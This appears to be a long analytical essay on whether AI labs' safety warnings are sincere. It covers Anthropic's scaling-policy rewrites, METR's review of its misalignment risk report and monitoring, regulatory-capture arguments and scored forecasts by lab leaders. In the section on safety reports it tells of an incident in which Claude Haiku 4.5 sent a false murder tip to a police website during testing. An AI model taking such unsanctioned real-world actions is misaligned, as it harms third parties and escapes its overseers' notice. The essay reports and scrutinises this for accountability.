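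Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It argued that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so Anthropic couldn't use the results to persuade others to act. The US government had turned against regulation, and no company could reach the highest levels of security without government help. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

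Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They doubt Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think an honest revision is better than a promise the company wouldn't have kept. They also repeat an argument from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. But they fault the company for letting people believe its commitment was firmer than it was. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

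Under the policy's wording, this change was a revision. Anthropic had said from the start that it would update the policy, and it isn't known to have trained or released a model that its rules at the time prohibited. It also wrote that the situation it fears, in which a careful lab pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". That weakens the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means the company gave up its best-known promise before it was tested.

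The dates of the revisions are more worrying than any single change, because Anthropic has several times loosened a requirement shortly before it would have mattered:

- **March 2025:** Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. Two months later it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.
- **May 2025:** In the same month as that activation, it widened the group of insiders whom ASL-3 security doesn't have to stop from stealing a model.
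- **February 2026:** On the 10th it said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. A model that could do so would have obliged Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The rewrite, two weeks later, removed both the threshold and the obligation.

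Even a conscientious company would make many of its changes when it first has to apply a rule, because that is when people find out what is wrong with it. But such a company would presumably find that some rules were too weak, and Anthropic did find a few. In March 2025 it also added a new threshold for help with weapons programmes. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, the power to demand outside reviews of its risk reports. However, the major changes on the central question of when it has to stop have given Anthropic more freedom.

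The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and one of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Between 2024 and 2026, all four companies also reversed their earlier bans on military uses of their AI.

Rewriting its own policy doesn't cancel the commitments a lab made in Seoul. Labs promised there not to develop a model whose risks are intolerable, with no exception for when rivals are careless. The companies may reply that the commitments let them decide which risks are intolerable. If so, they can build any model and still keep the promise by moving the threshold.

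### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

Some critics accuse Anthropic of breaking an even bigger promise, which was not to push AI's abilities beyond what its rivals had already reached. They date the breach to March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and published test results in which the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4.

The evidence for such a promise comes mostly from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, reportedly got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Anthropic's public behaviour in its first two years fitted this, since it held Claude back until other public models had come closer to matching it. Someone who read Anthropic's explanation for the delay could easily have thought it was describing a general rule.

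However, nobody has produced a written promise by Anthropic to stay behind its competitors, and many of its employees have disputed that it ever made one. In the spring of 2023, TechCrunch reported on a presentation to investors in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available, which is hard to reconcile with staying behind. In its scaling policy that September, which dealt with models more dangerous than any that existed, Anthropic wrote that "our goal is not to prohibit development of these models". It promised to build them safely, without saying that another company had to build them first.

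Anthropic doesn't seem to have made this promise to the public. Amodei may have said something like it in private, though outsiders can't check. People who invested or took a job because of it would have a real grievance. Some employees reportedly advised a critic to ignore any vague remarks about the frontier and hold the company to its scaling policy, because that was an explicit commitment, but this looks like poor advice after February 2026.

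### Promises kept

The best example of a kept promise also comes from the scaling policy. Anthropic had said it would not release a model at ASL-3 without stronger safeguards. In May 2025 it put those safeguards in place, including filters that block questions about weapons, although it was not sure its models had crossed the ASL-3 threshold.

Anthropic's public log of policy changes contains several smaller examples. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by any clearly more capable model, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By April it had also started some ambitious security research and written an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards, which were two of the goals it had set that winter. These goals were easy to meet, but a company that had lost interest in its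 promises might still have missed them.

The log also includes Anthropic's October 2024 admission that it hadn't fully followed its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The second failing matters more, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic said the risk had been minimal and that it was now tracking such gaps. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which made the deadline easier to meet.

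OpenAI has kept promises too. Wang and colleagues gave it 25 of 30 points. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned a point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. In September 2026, both also promised to let in embedded evaluators, and they began doing so within about two months.

Companies have mostly kept promises to publish, test and consult. They have had much more trouble keeping promises that would take computing power from products or stop a model. Reports and tests cost money too, but they rarely put a company behind its competitors.

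### Whether safety reports can be relied on

Since Anthropic has largely replaced its promise to pause with a promise to report, the quality of its reports now matters a lot. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic has committed to paying for an outside check about once a year, but only of whether it followed its main procedures. It has to commission an outside review of a risk report's substance only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information.

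In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of part of Anthropic's latest risk report. METR had advised Anthropic on its first scaling policy, under its old name, ARC Evals, so it isn't a hostile outsider. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the way it trains its models to behave.

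That reason is much less comforting because the models keep getting more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Even if the report's conclusion was correct, it provides little reassurance if nobody knows whether those methods work.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for leaving them out, such as security, and it deserves credit for showing them to a reviewer who was free to criticise it. But anyone who read only the public report would have got too favourable a picture.

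An incident in July 2026 supports METR's doubts about the monitoring. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip did no known harm, because it was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October, along with other cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

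Anthropic isn't known to have hidden the tip, and it published an account that didn't help its reputation, but it could report the tip only after noticing it. In the July version of its scaling policy, Anthropic planned to reach an "eyes on everything" state, with complete records of its AI development that other AI systems would search for signs of trouble, by the time its models could do the work of its whole research staff. That same month, one of its weaker models wrote to the police, and Anthropic didn't tell the police about it until the autumn.

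## Whether the companies seek laws that favour them

Asking for regulation seems like good evidence that a lab's warnings are sincere, because a lab can rewrite its own safety policy but not a law. But David Sacks, the Trump adviser who dared the labs to slow down on their own, thinks they exaggerate the danger so that governments will pass laws that hurt their competitors.

### The regulatory capture argument

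Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made this charge in October 2023. He wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were doing "massive corporate lobbying" to capture AI regulation, and that if they succeeded, a few companies would control the technology. Two years later Sacks accused Anthropic of much the same thing. The idea also reached the President's staff. A leaked draft executive order from late 2025 blamed state AI laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*.

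The argument rests on fixed costs. Suppose a law requires tests, lawyers and paperwork that cost $5 million a year, whatever the size of the company. A lab with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend a quarter. The start-up might close or sell itself to the lab. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, also can't recall the copies or see what people do with them, so a legal duty to do either would amount to a ban. A large firm can therefore gain from a law that costs it money, as long as the law harms its rivals more.

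Companies can seek laws that favour them without anyone lying. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two groups of supporters, Baptists who disapproved of drinking and bootleggers who sold liquor illegally when the shops were shut. Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm funds AI start-ups, applied this to AI in 2023 and cast the heads of the big labs as bootleggers, though one person can both sincerely believe in a law and profit from it.

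The details of what companies ask for are more informative than the fact that they ask. If the labs mainly wanted to hurt smaller rivals, we would expect them to seek:

- **Low size thresholds**, so that the law covers small firms too.
- **Licensing**, because an established company has the staff and contacts to get a licence.
- **Protection from lawsuits** for companies that comply, since big companies can best afford to comply.
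- **Duties that open models can't meet**, such as being able to shut down every copy.
- **Preemption**, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same matter, once the companies have helped to write the federal law.

Preemption is a poor test of Sacks's theory, because a company that simply wanted as little regulation as possible would ask for it too.

### California and New York

The theory is weakest at explaining the thresholds that spare smaller developers. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its successor, SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, would exempt any company that neither earns $500 million from AI nor spends $1 billion on AI research. None of these would burden a start-up of the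 kind Sacks and Andreessen worry about. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he complained that it left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

A law could still harm start-ups indirectly. They often build on open models from large companies, and would suffer if the law made Meta stop releasing them. Anthropic has also asked for a lower threshold of computing power. When it endorsed SB 53, it called the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations acceptable to start with but worried that some powerful models would not be covered. Its 2026 proposal lowers the threshold to 10²⁵, which would cover more of its competitors' models, though only at companies above the financial thresholds.

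SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut down the models they controlled. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author that the bill would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported the bill. OpenAI and Google were two of the three companies whose leaders LeCun had accused of seeking regulatory capture, and their opposition to the strictest AI bill proposed at the time is hard to explain if they wanted strict laws.

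In July 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, including removing the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred and dropping the plan for a new agency to oversee these models. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Critics point out that Anthropic weakened the bill, while defenders point out that it and Musk's company were the only big labs that ended up supporting it.

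Amodei gave his own account on 7 December 2026 in a reply to a critic on X, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) printed in Chinese translation. He had concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral. So he worked on the bill for several hours a day for weeks, drafting alternative versions himself and trying to get other companies to soften their opposition, which he thinks they nearly did. He also says an investor sent him mafia-style threats demanding that Anthropic oppose the bill outright.

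Nobody can check most of this, and Newsom vetoed the amended bill. But Anthropic asked for a milder law, which doesn't fit the theory that it wanted a harsh one to crush small competitors. If it had wanted no law at all, it would have joined OpenAI and Google in opposing the bill. Anthropic acted like a firm that wanted a law it could accept, and a company might want that out of either concern about safety or self-interest.

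Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a disclosure law, three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. It argued that without the law, labs would be tempted to cut back their safety programmes to compete, and that mandatory disclosure would create "a level playing field". This is a good argument for regulation, but it also suits Anthropic, which already published much of what the law requires when some of its rivals didn't. OpenAI didn't endorse the bill, and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to federal or European safety arrangements.

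Amodei denies that Anthropic settled for a weak law. He says it had drafted a stronger version, but the bill's authors had to compromise until one other large AI company would at least stay neutral. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and European rules, found that the strictest state proposals failed while more moderate ones became law. That supports Amodei's view that compromise was necessary, but the stricter bills failed partly because AI companies lobbied against them.

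New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. When legislators passed it in June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark objected that its fines could endanger smaller companies, an argument that Anthropic's accusers have used against the company. But the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

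### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that he would set up an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. Nothing else in any lab's record fits the capture argument as well. Yet OpenAI had sought lighter rules in Europe. In June *Time* reported, from documents it obtained from the European Commission, that the company had lobbied officials in 2022 not to classify general-purpose systems as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, a category that brings heavy duties. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote. The text that the European Parliament approved did not automatically put such systems in that category, though it created separate duties for the models behind them.

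By May 2025 Altman no longer supported licensing. He told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Two months earlier OpenAI had asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In the early summer of 2026 it proposed a national law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a line-by-line commentary on that proposal, found that OpenAI had specified the preemption of state laws far more fully than the tests, danger thresholds and outside assessors on which the rest of the proposal depended.

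A company seeking regulatory capture would be unlikely to abandon licensing, the most effective barrier to newcomers. OpenAI's record looks more like that of an ordinary large company that talks about regulation in general terms but resists specific proposals. That record is a reason not to take Altman's 2023 testimony at face value, but it doesn't fit the plot for regulatory capture that LeCun described.

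### The other side's interests

Opponents of regulation have money at stake too. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away open models and would have had to comply with SB 1047. The French start-up Mistral lobbied in 2023 against the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which would have applied to its product. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Businesses also try to avoid regulation much more often than they try to obtain it.

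The clearest evidence is campaign spending. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favoured light national rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own campaign groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI regulation. After the November elections, the newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well.

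Anthropic's gift is about equally consistent with an attempt at regulatory capture and with sincere concern about safety. Brockman's gift is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's warnings. He gave in his own name, but he helps run a company that calls for international oversight of superintelligence, and he paid for a campaign against a legislator who had got a modest safety law passed.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

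In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal AI law that would override some state laws. Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

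In its June proposals, Anthropic said that Congress should not preempt state law unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and that any preemption should be "surgical". The company also wanted to give the government the power to block dangerous models, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to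 persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would check the labs, and the labs could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

Safety advocates objected to almost all of Anthropic's bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. The evaluators could certify themselves, and Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The court would not have to defer to Commerce or to the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer and its users, but Nathan Calvin pointed out that the bill did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale.

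The bill would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have tightened the rules later. But Hashim said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models escaping containment and AI that automates AI research.

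Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied on X within days, and Mowshowitz reproduced his statement at length. Cimino said the draft turned the June framework into legislative language because congressional offices had asked what that would look like. He promised to rewrite the preemption section so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He said the section was included because some members of Congress won't vote for an AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere else. The damage thresholds came from California law, he said, and might need another look. He also defended a role for the courts in blocking models, comparing it with emergency orders on workplace safety.

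Mowshowitz answered that the comparison counts against the bill. Under American workplace law, a judge can halt a dangerous operation before hearing the employer's side. He thought a model capable of irreversible harm would require at least that power, and that Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

Amodei returned to the subject in his December reply, saying that the draft should not have looked like a complete bill and that its preemption was too broad. He said he hadn't read it because it wasn't a serious attempt to get a law passed. He also argued that having to justify its decisions to a judge tends to make an agency more rigorous. An agency that can block models at will, he said, never has to follow a disciplined procedure, so it may become lax about what it approves. That is plausible for everyday regulation, and Anthropic had reason to fear arbitrary power after the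 White House shut down its flagship models in June. But the argument doesn't explain why the judge should weigh the developer's losses and not the danger to the public.

It is also hard to believe that nobody meant the draft seriously. When the text leaked, an Anthropic spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026). Amodei maintains that Anthropic has always lobbied for exactly what it proposes in public, but the June framework called for standards for evaluators and the draft had none. He also takes credit for helping Illinois pass the country's strongest AI law, which his company's draft would presumably have overridden.

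This is the best evidence that Anthropic has sought a law in its own favour. The bill would have put light duties on large labs and protected them from stricter state laws. That is regulatory capture, though it differs from the kind Sacks had in mind because the bill wouldn't have burdened small firms.

### The pacing proposals

A month before the leak, Amodei had published his essay on pacing the frontier, which set out three steps. Every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei noted that some forms of agreement between labs would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. He wrote that coordination would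 give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Sceptics can read that phrase as describing a cartel. But suppose two ferry captains both think the fog is too thick to sail, and each sails anyway because the other would otherwise take all the passengers. An agreement to wait would make everyone safer, and neither captain would lose passengers to the other. It would also save them fuel and stop a third captain from overtaking them, so captains who cared only about money could want much the same agreement.

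His November essay is easier to test because it concerns legislation. In it, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power to hold back models that fail on safety. The speed limit would make a lab wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to build the next one. He also reversed the leaked draft's position on state law. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

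Some safety researchers still found this too weak. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, and therefore an agreement with China, which the second essay hardly mentions.

The White House's response was mixed. Sacks attributed the September calls for a slowdown to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to ABC News. Yet on 29 September the administration and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says the accord encouraged steps similar to embedding evaluators. When the November essay came out, Sacks called its plan regulatory capture, Axios reported in December.

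### Whom each request would bind

| Request | Who made it | Whom it would mainly bind | Which motive it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful models | OpenAI in 2023, later dropped | All frontier labs, and newcomers most of all | Capture and concern |
| Compulsory disclosure, as in SB 53 | Anthropic | Labs that published less than Anthropic already did | Capture and concern |
| Embedded evaluators required by law | Anthropic | Labs that haven't already admitted them | Capture and concern |
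| Tighter limits on chip exports to China | Anthropic | Chinese labs and American chip makers | Capture and concern |
| Federal preemption of state safety laws | OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic in its leaked draft | State governments | Self-interest, unless the federal law is very strong |
| Blocking a model only through a court that weighs the developer's losses | Anthropic, in its leaked draft | The Commerce Department | Self-interest, or fear of arbitrary government |
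| Full liability even for companies that obey the rules | Amodei in November | Every developer, including Anthropic | Concern |
| A wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Amodei in November | The labs in the lead, including Anthropic | Concern |

Of Anthropic's requests, the wait is the hardest to explain by self-interest. It would hold back whichever lab had the strongest model while the others caught up, and Anthropic has often had the strongest model. Full liability is also the opposite of what we would expect from the capture argument, though Anthropic has been fairly consistent on liability, since Cimino said that even the leaked draft preserved companies' liability under state common law.

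Both requests appear in an essay, and Anthropic has so far given up nothing by making them. Its June framework was also stricter than the draft its lobbyists were circulating by the autumn. Amodei said in December that Anthropic would support or seek to amend state and federal bills according to how well they matched his five elements, and that he would be personally involved. The new Congress meets in January, and Anthropic's letters and proposed amendments will show whether its lobbyists ask for the same law as Amodei.

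## How accurate lab leaders' predictions have been

Amodei wants limits on AI soon because he thinks it could become dangerous within about a year. Lab leaders have published forecasts like this for long enough that we can compare some of them with what happened. Accuracy is weak evidence of sincerity, but it helps us judge how far to trust the dates in the warnings, which we couldn't judge from the leaders' early statements.

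### What makes a prediction scorable

To score a prediction, we need its exact wording, a deadline, a probability and a test that both sides would accept. Most public statements about AI lack at least one of these. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list on LessWrong, quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who said that humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. Nobody will be able to say when that time ran out. The journalist Kevin Roose, also quoted in the list, predicted that at least one company would claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, to have created artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any mental task a person can. His forecast is easy to check because it only concerns what a company will announce.

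Lab leaders seldom give probabilities for their forecasts. In January 2025 Altman wrote that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". If he meant a 30% chance, he thought this probably wouldn't happen, so his forecast would have leaned the right way even if nothing happened. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), from an anonymous website, gave him 4 out of 10, because some companies were using agents but few had changed much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marked the same sentence as a miss.

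When forecasters state probabilities, we can measure their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them will happen. Someone who makes two or three dated predictions about AI a year makes too few to be checked this way, unlike a weather forecaster.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how close a set of probabilities came to the truth. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For each forecast, we take the difference between the probability and the outcome and square it, and then we average the results:

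Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible score is 1. Suppose Nadia and Tom each make three forecasts about their town.

| Event | Did it happen? | Nadia's probability | Nadia's score | Tom's probability | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new bridge opens by June | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| The mayor resigns by June | No | 60% | 0.36 | 100% | 1 |
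| The river floods by June | No | 10% | 0.01 | 0% | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.14 | | 0.33 |

Both leaned the right way twice and the wrong way once, but Tom scored much worse because he was certain about the mayor. He even did worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50% every time.

### Lists of famous failures

The AI Forecast Ledger records what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of the twelve forecasts it tracks and counted only one as a success. This 20% success rate is not a reliable estimate for AI forecasts in general, because loud predictions tend to be extreme and modest ones get less attention.

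Graders also have to choose what to measure. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The ledger counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase shows his advice was bad, but his forecast was about how well machines would read scans, and a hospital can buy excellent software and still hire more doctors.

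The ledger credits Yudkowsky with its one success, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did so with 35 points out of 42. But in the exchange that led to the forecast, Yudkowsky had put the chance at "at least 16%", against 8% from Paul Christiano. He was closer than Christiano, but a 16% forecast for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.71, which is bad.

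### Thirteen predictions

The table groups well-known predictions by subject: capability (what AI can do), business (who uses it or pays for it), and harm (the damage it does or makes possible). The predictions are hand-picked, so the share that came true doesn't measure anyone's general accuracy.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | |
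| Legg, 2011 | A 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018 and 50% by 2028 | 2028 | Open |
| Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Missed, though Anthropic itself got there a year late |
| Anthropic, March 2025, citing Amodei | "Powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
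| Hassabis, 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Open |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | Within a year, "maybe half the development" of one project by AI | April 2026 | Unclear |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 "will likely see" systems that "can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Came true |
| **Business** | | | |
| OpenAI, late 2024 | A target of a billion users | End of 2025 | Missed |
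| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | An AI assistant will reach "more than 1 billion people", with Meta's in the lead | End of 2025 | The number came true, but the lead is doubtful |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents "may" join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Disputed |
| **Harm** | | | |
| Amodei, July 2023 | A "substantial risk" that AI could supply every missing step for large biological attacks in two to three years | July 2026 | Hard to tell |
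| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | May 2030 | Open |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | September 2027 | Open |

### Who writes the code

Amodei's forecast about code has caused more argument than any other in the table. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* quotes him more fully, adding that within a year AI might be writing "essentially all of the code". He didn't say whose code he meant, but *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) took him to mean everyone's, which is the natural reading. On that reading he was badly wrong, and ITPro found the industry far below 90% at the end of the six months.

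*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, considers the more charitable reading, that Amodei was talking about his own company. It argues that the forecast had probably not come true even there, seven months after he made it. Anthropic's later figures support that doubt. In January 2026 a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of the company's code. In May AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, according to Salvatico's *Claude já escreve 80% do código da Anthropic e assusta a empresa* (2026). The share passed 90% in September 2026, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). Amodei had expected the change within six months, but at Anthropic it took up to eighteen.

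Elsewhere the share varied widely. Google was not far behind Anthropic in 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. But DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* reports that early that year, developers at more than 500 organisations estimated that AI wrote around 30% of their merged code. Fortune cites a study in *Science* which found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers published on GitHub. These sources measure different things. For example, DX asks developers for estimates, while Anthropic counts its own code. But the gap between 30% and 90% is too large for these differences to explain.

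A share of code is also an odd measure of progress. The 45-fold rise in productivity in TecStudio's headline is a rise in the amount of code per engineer since 2024. If AI wrote exactly 90% of that code, Anthropic's engineers would still be writing four and a half times as much by hand as their entire output in 2024. That is hard to believe, so either AI's share is well above 90% or the company counts the two figures differently. The amount of code has also grown so much that it can't be used to judge how much useful software the company produces.

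Zuckerberg's forecast was more modest and is harder to check. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) shows that he was talking about a single project. According to TechSpot, Meta's internal documents set a late-2025 target for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups. That target doesn't show what Meta achieved, and an agent can assist with a change that a person mostly wrote.

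### Smarter than any human

Musk made his forecast at least twice. In March 2024 he gave the version in the table and added that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029 (*Elon Musk*, 2024, on the Inquirer's technology site). The following month his "guess" was that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*).

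Musk named no test, but his forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading. Several teenagers outscored the best AI systems at the 2025 Olympiad, and that same year Claude gave staff discounts to nearly everyone who used its vending machines. AI has since solved mathematical problems that no human who tried them had solved, so in mathematics Musk may have been wrong by only a year or so. But he had made much the same forecast in July 2020, when he told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. A forecaster who keeps predicting the same event will probably be right eventually, and deserves little credit for the timing.

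Altman's June 2025 forecast about novel insights did better. AI had made few original discoveries when he made it, and by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. The forecast was vague enough that a much smaller success would have satisfied it. In September 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported a bolder version, in which Altman expected "extraordinarily capable models" by 2030 that could do things people can't. On a literal reading, AI's mathematical results have already met that forecast too.

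### Users and customers

Leaders have been less reliable about how quickly people would adopt their products. OpenAI aimed for a billion ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 and had about 900 million a week early in 2026. The shortfall was small, especially for a company whose staff had expected far fewer than a million users in ChatGPT's first week. A target also isn't quite a forecast, since managers often set targets they aren't sure they will reach.

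Meta announced in May 2025 that its assistant had a billion monthly users, which fulfilled the numerical part of Zuckerberg's prediction seven months early. It had put the assistant inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which billions of people already used. OpenAI missed its own target, but would have met it if it had counted monthly users and owned WhatsApp.

By August 2026 Altman was saying that he and other believers in AI had been too optimistic about how soon it would become part of ordinary life. Changing people's habits, he said on a podcast, "is much harder than the tech nerds realize" (Wright (2026), in *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time*). Wright noted that he was retreating amid a public backlash against data centres and complaints about cost, so he had reasons to lower expectations. He was still conceding something true. Businesses didn't reorganise themselves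 around agents in 2025, and Newport devoted an essay to the question, *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than working habits have changed. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, sooner than most outside forecasters expected. A small number of heavy users, especially programmers, can spend a great deal while most offices work much as they did before.

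### Why predictions of harm are the hardest to score

In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge people couldn't find in textbooks or on Google. He said AI could already supply some of that knowledge, though unreliably. Extrapolating two or three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that AI would be "able to fill in all the missing pieces" and let many more people carry out large-scale attacks.

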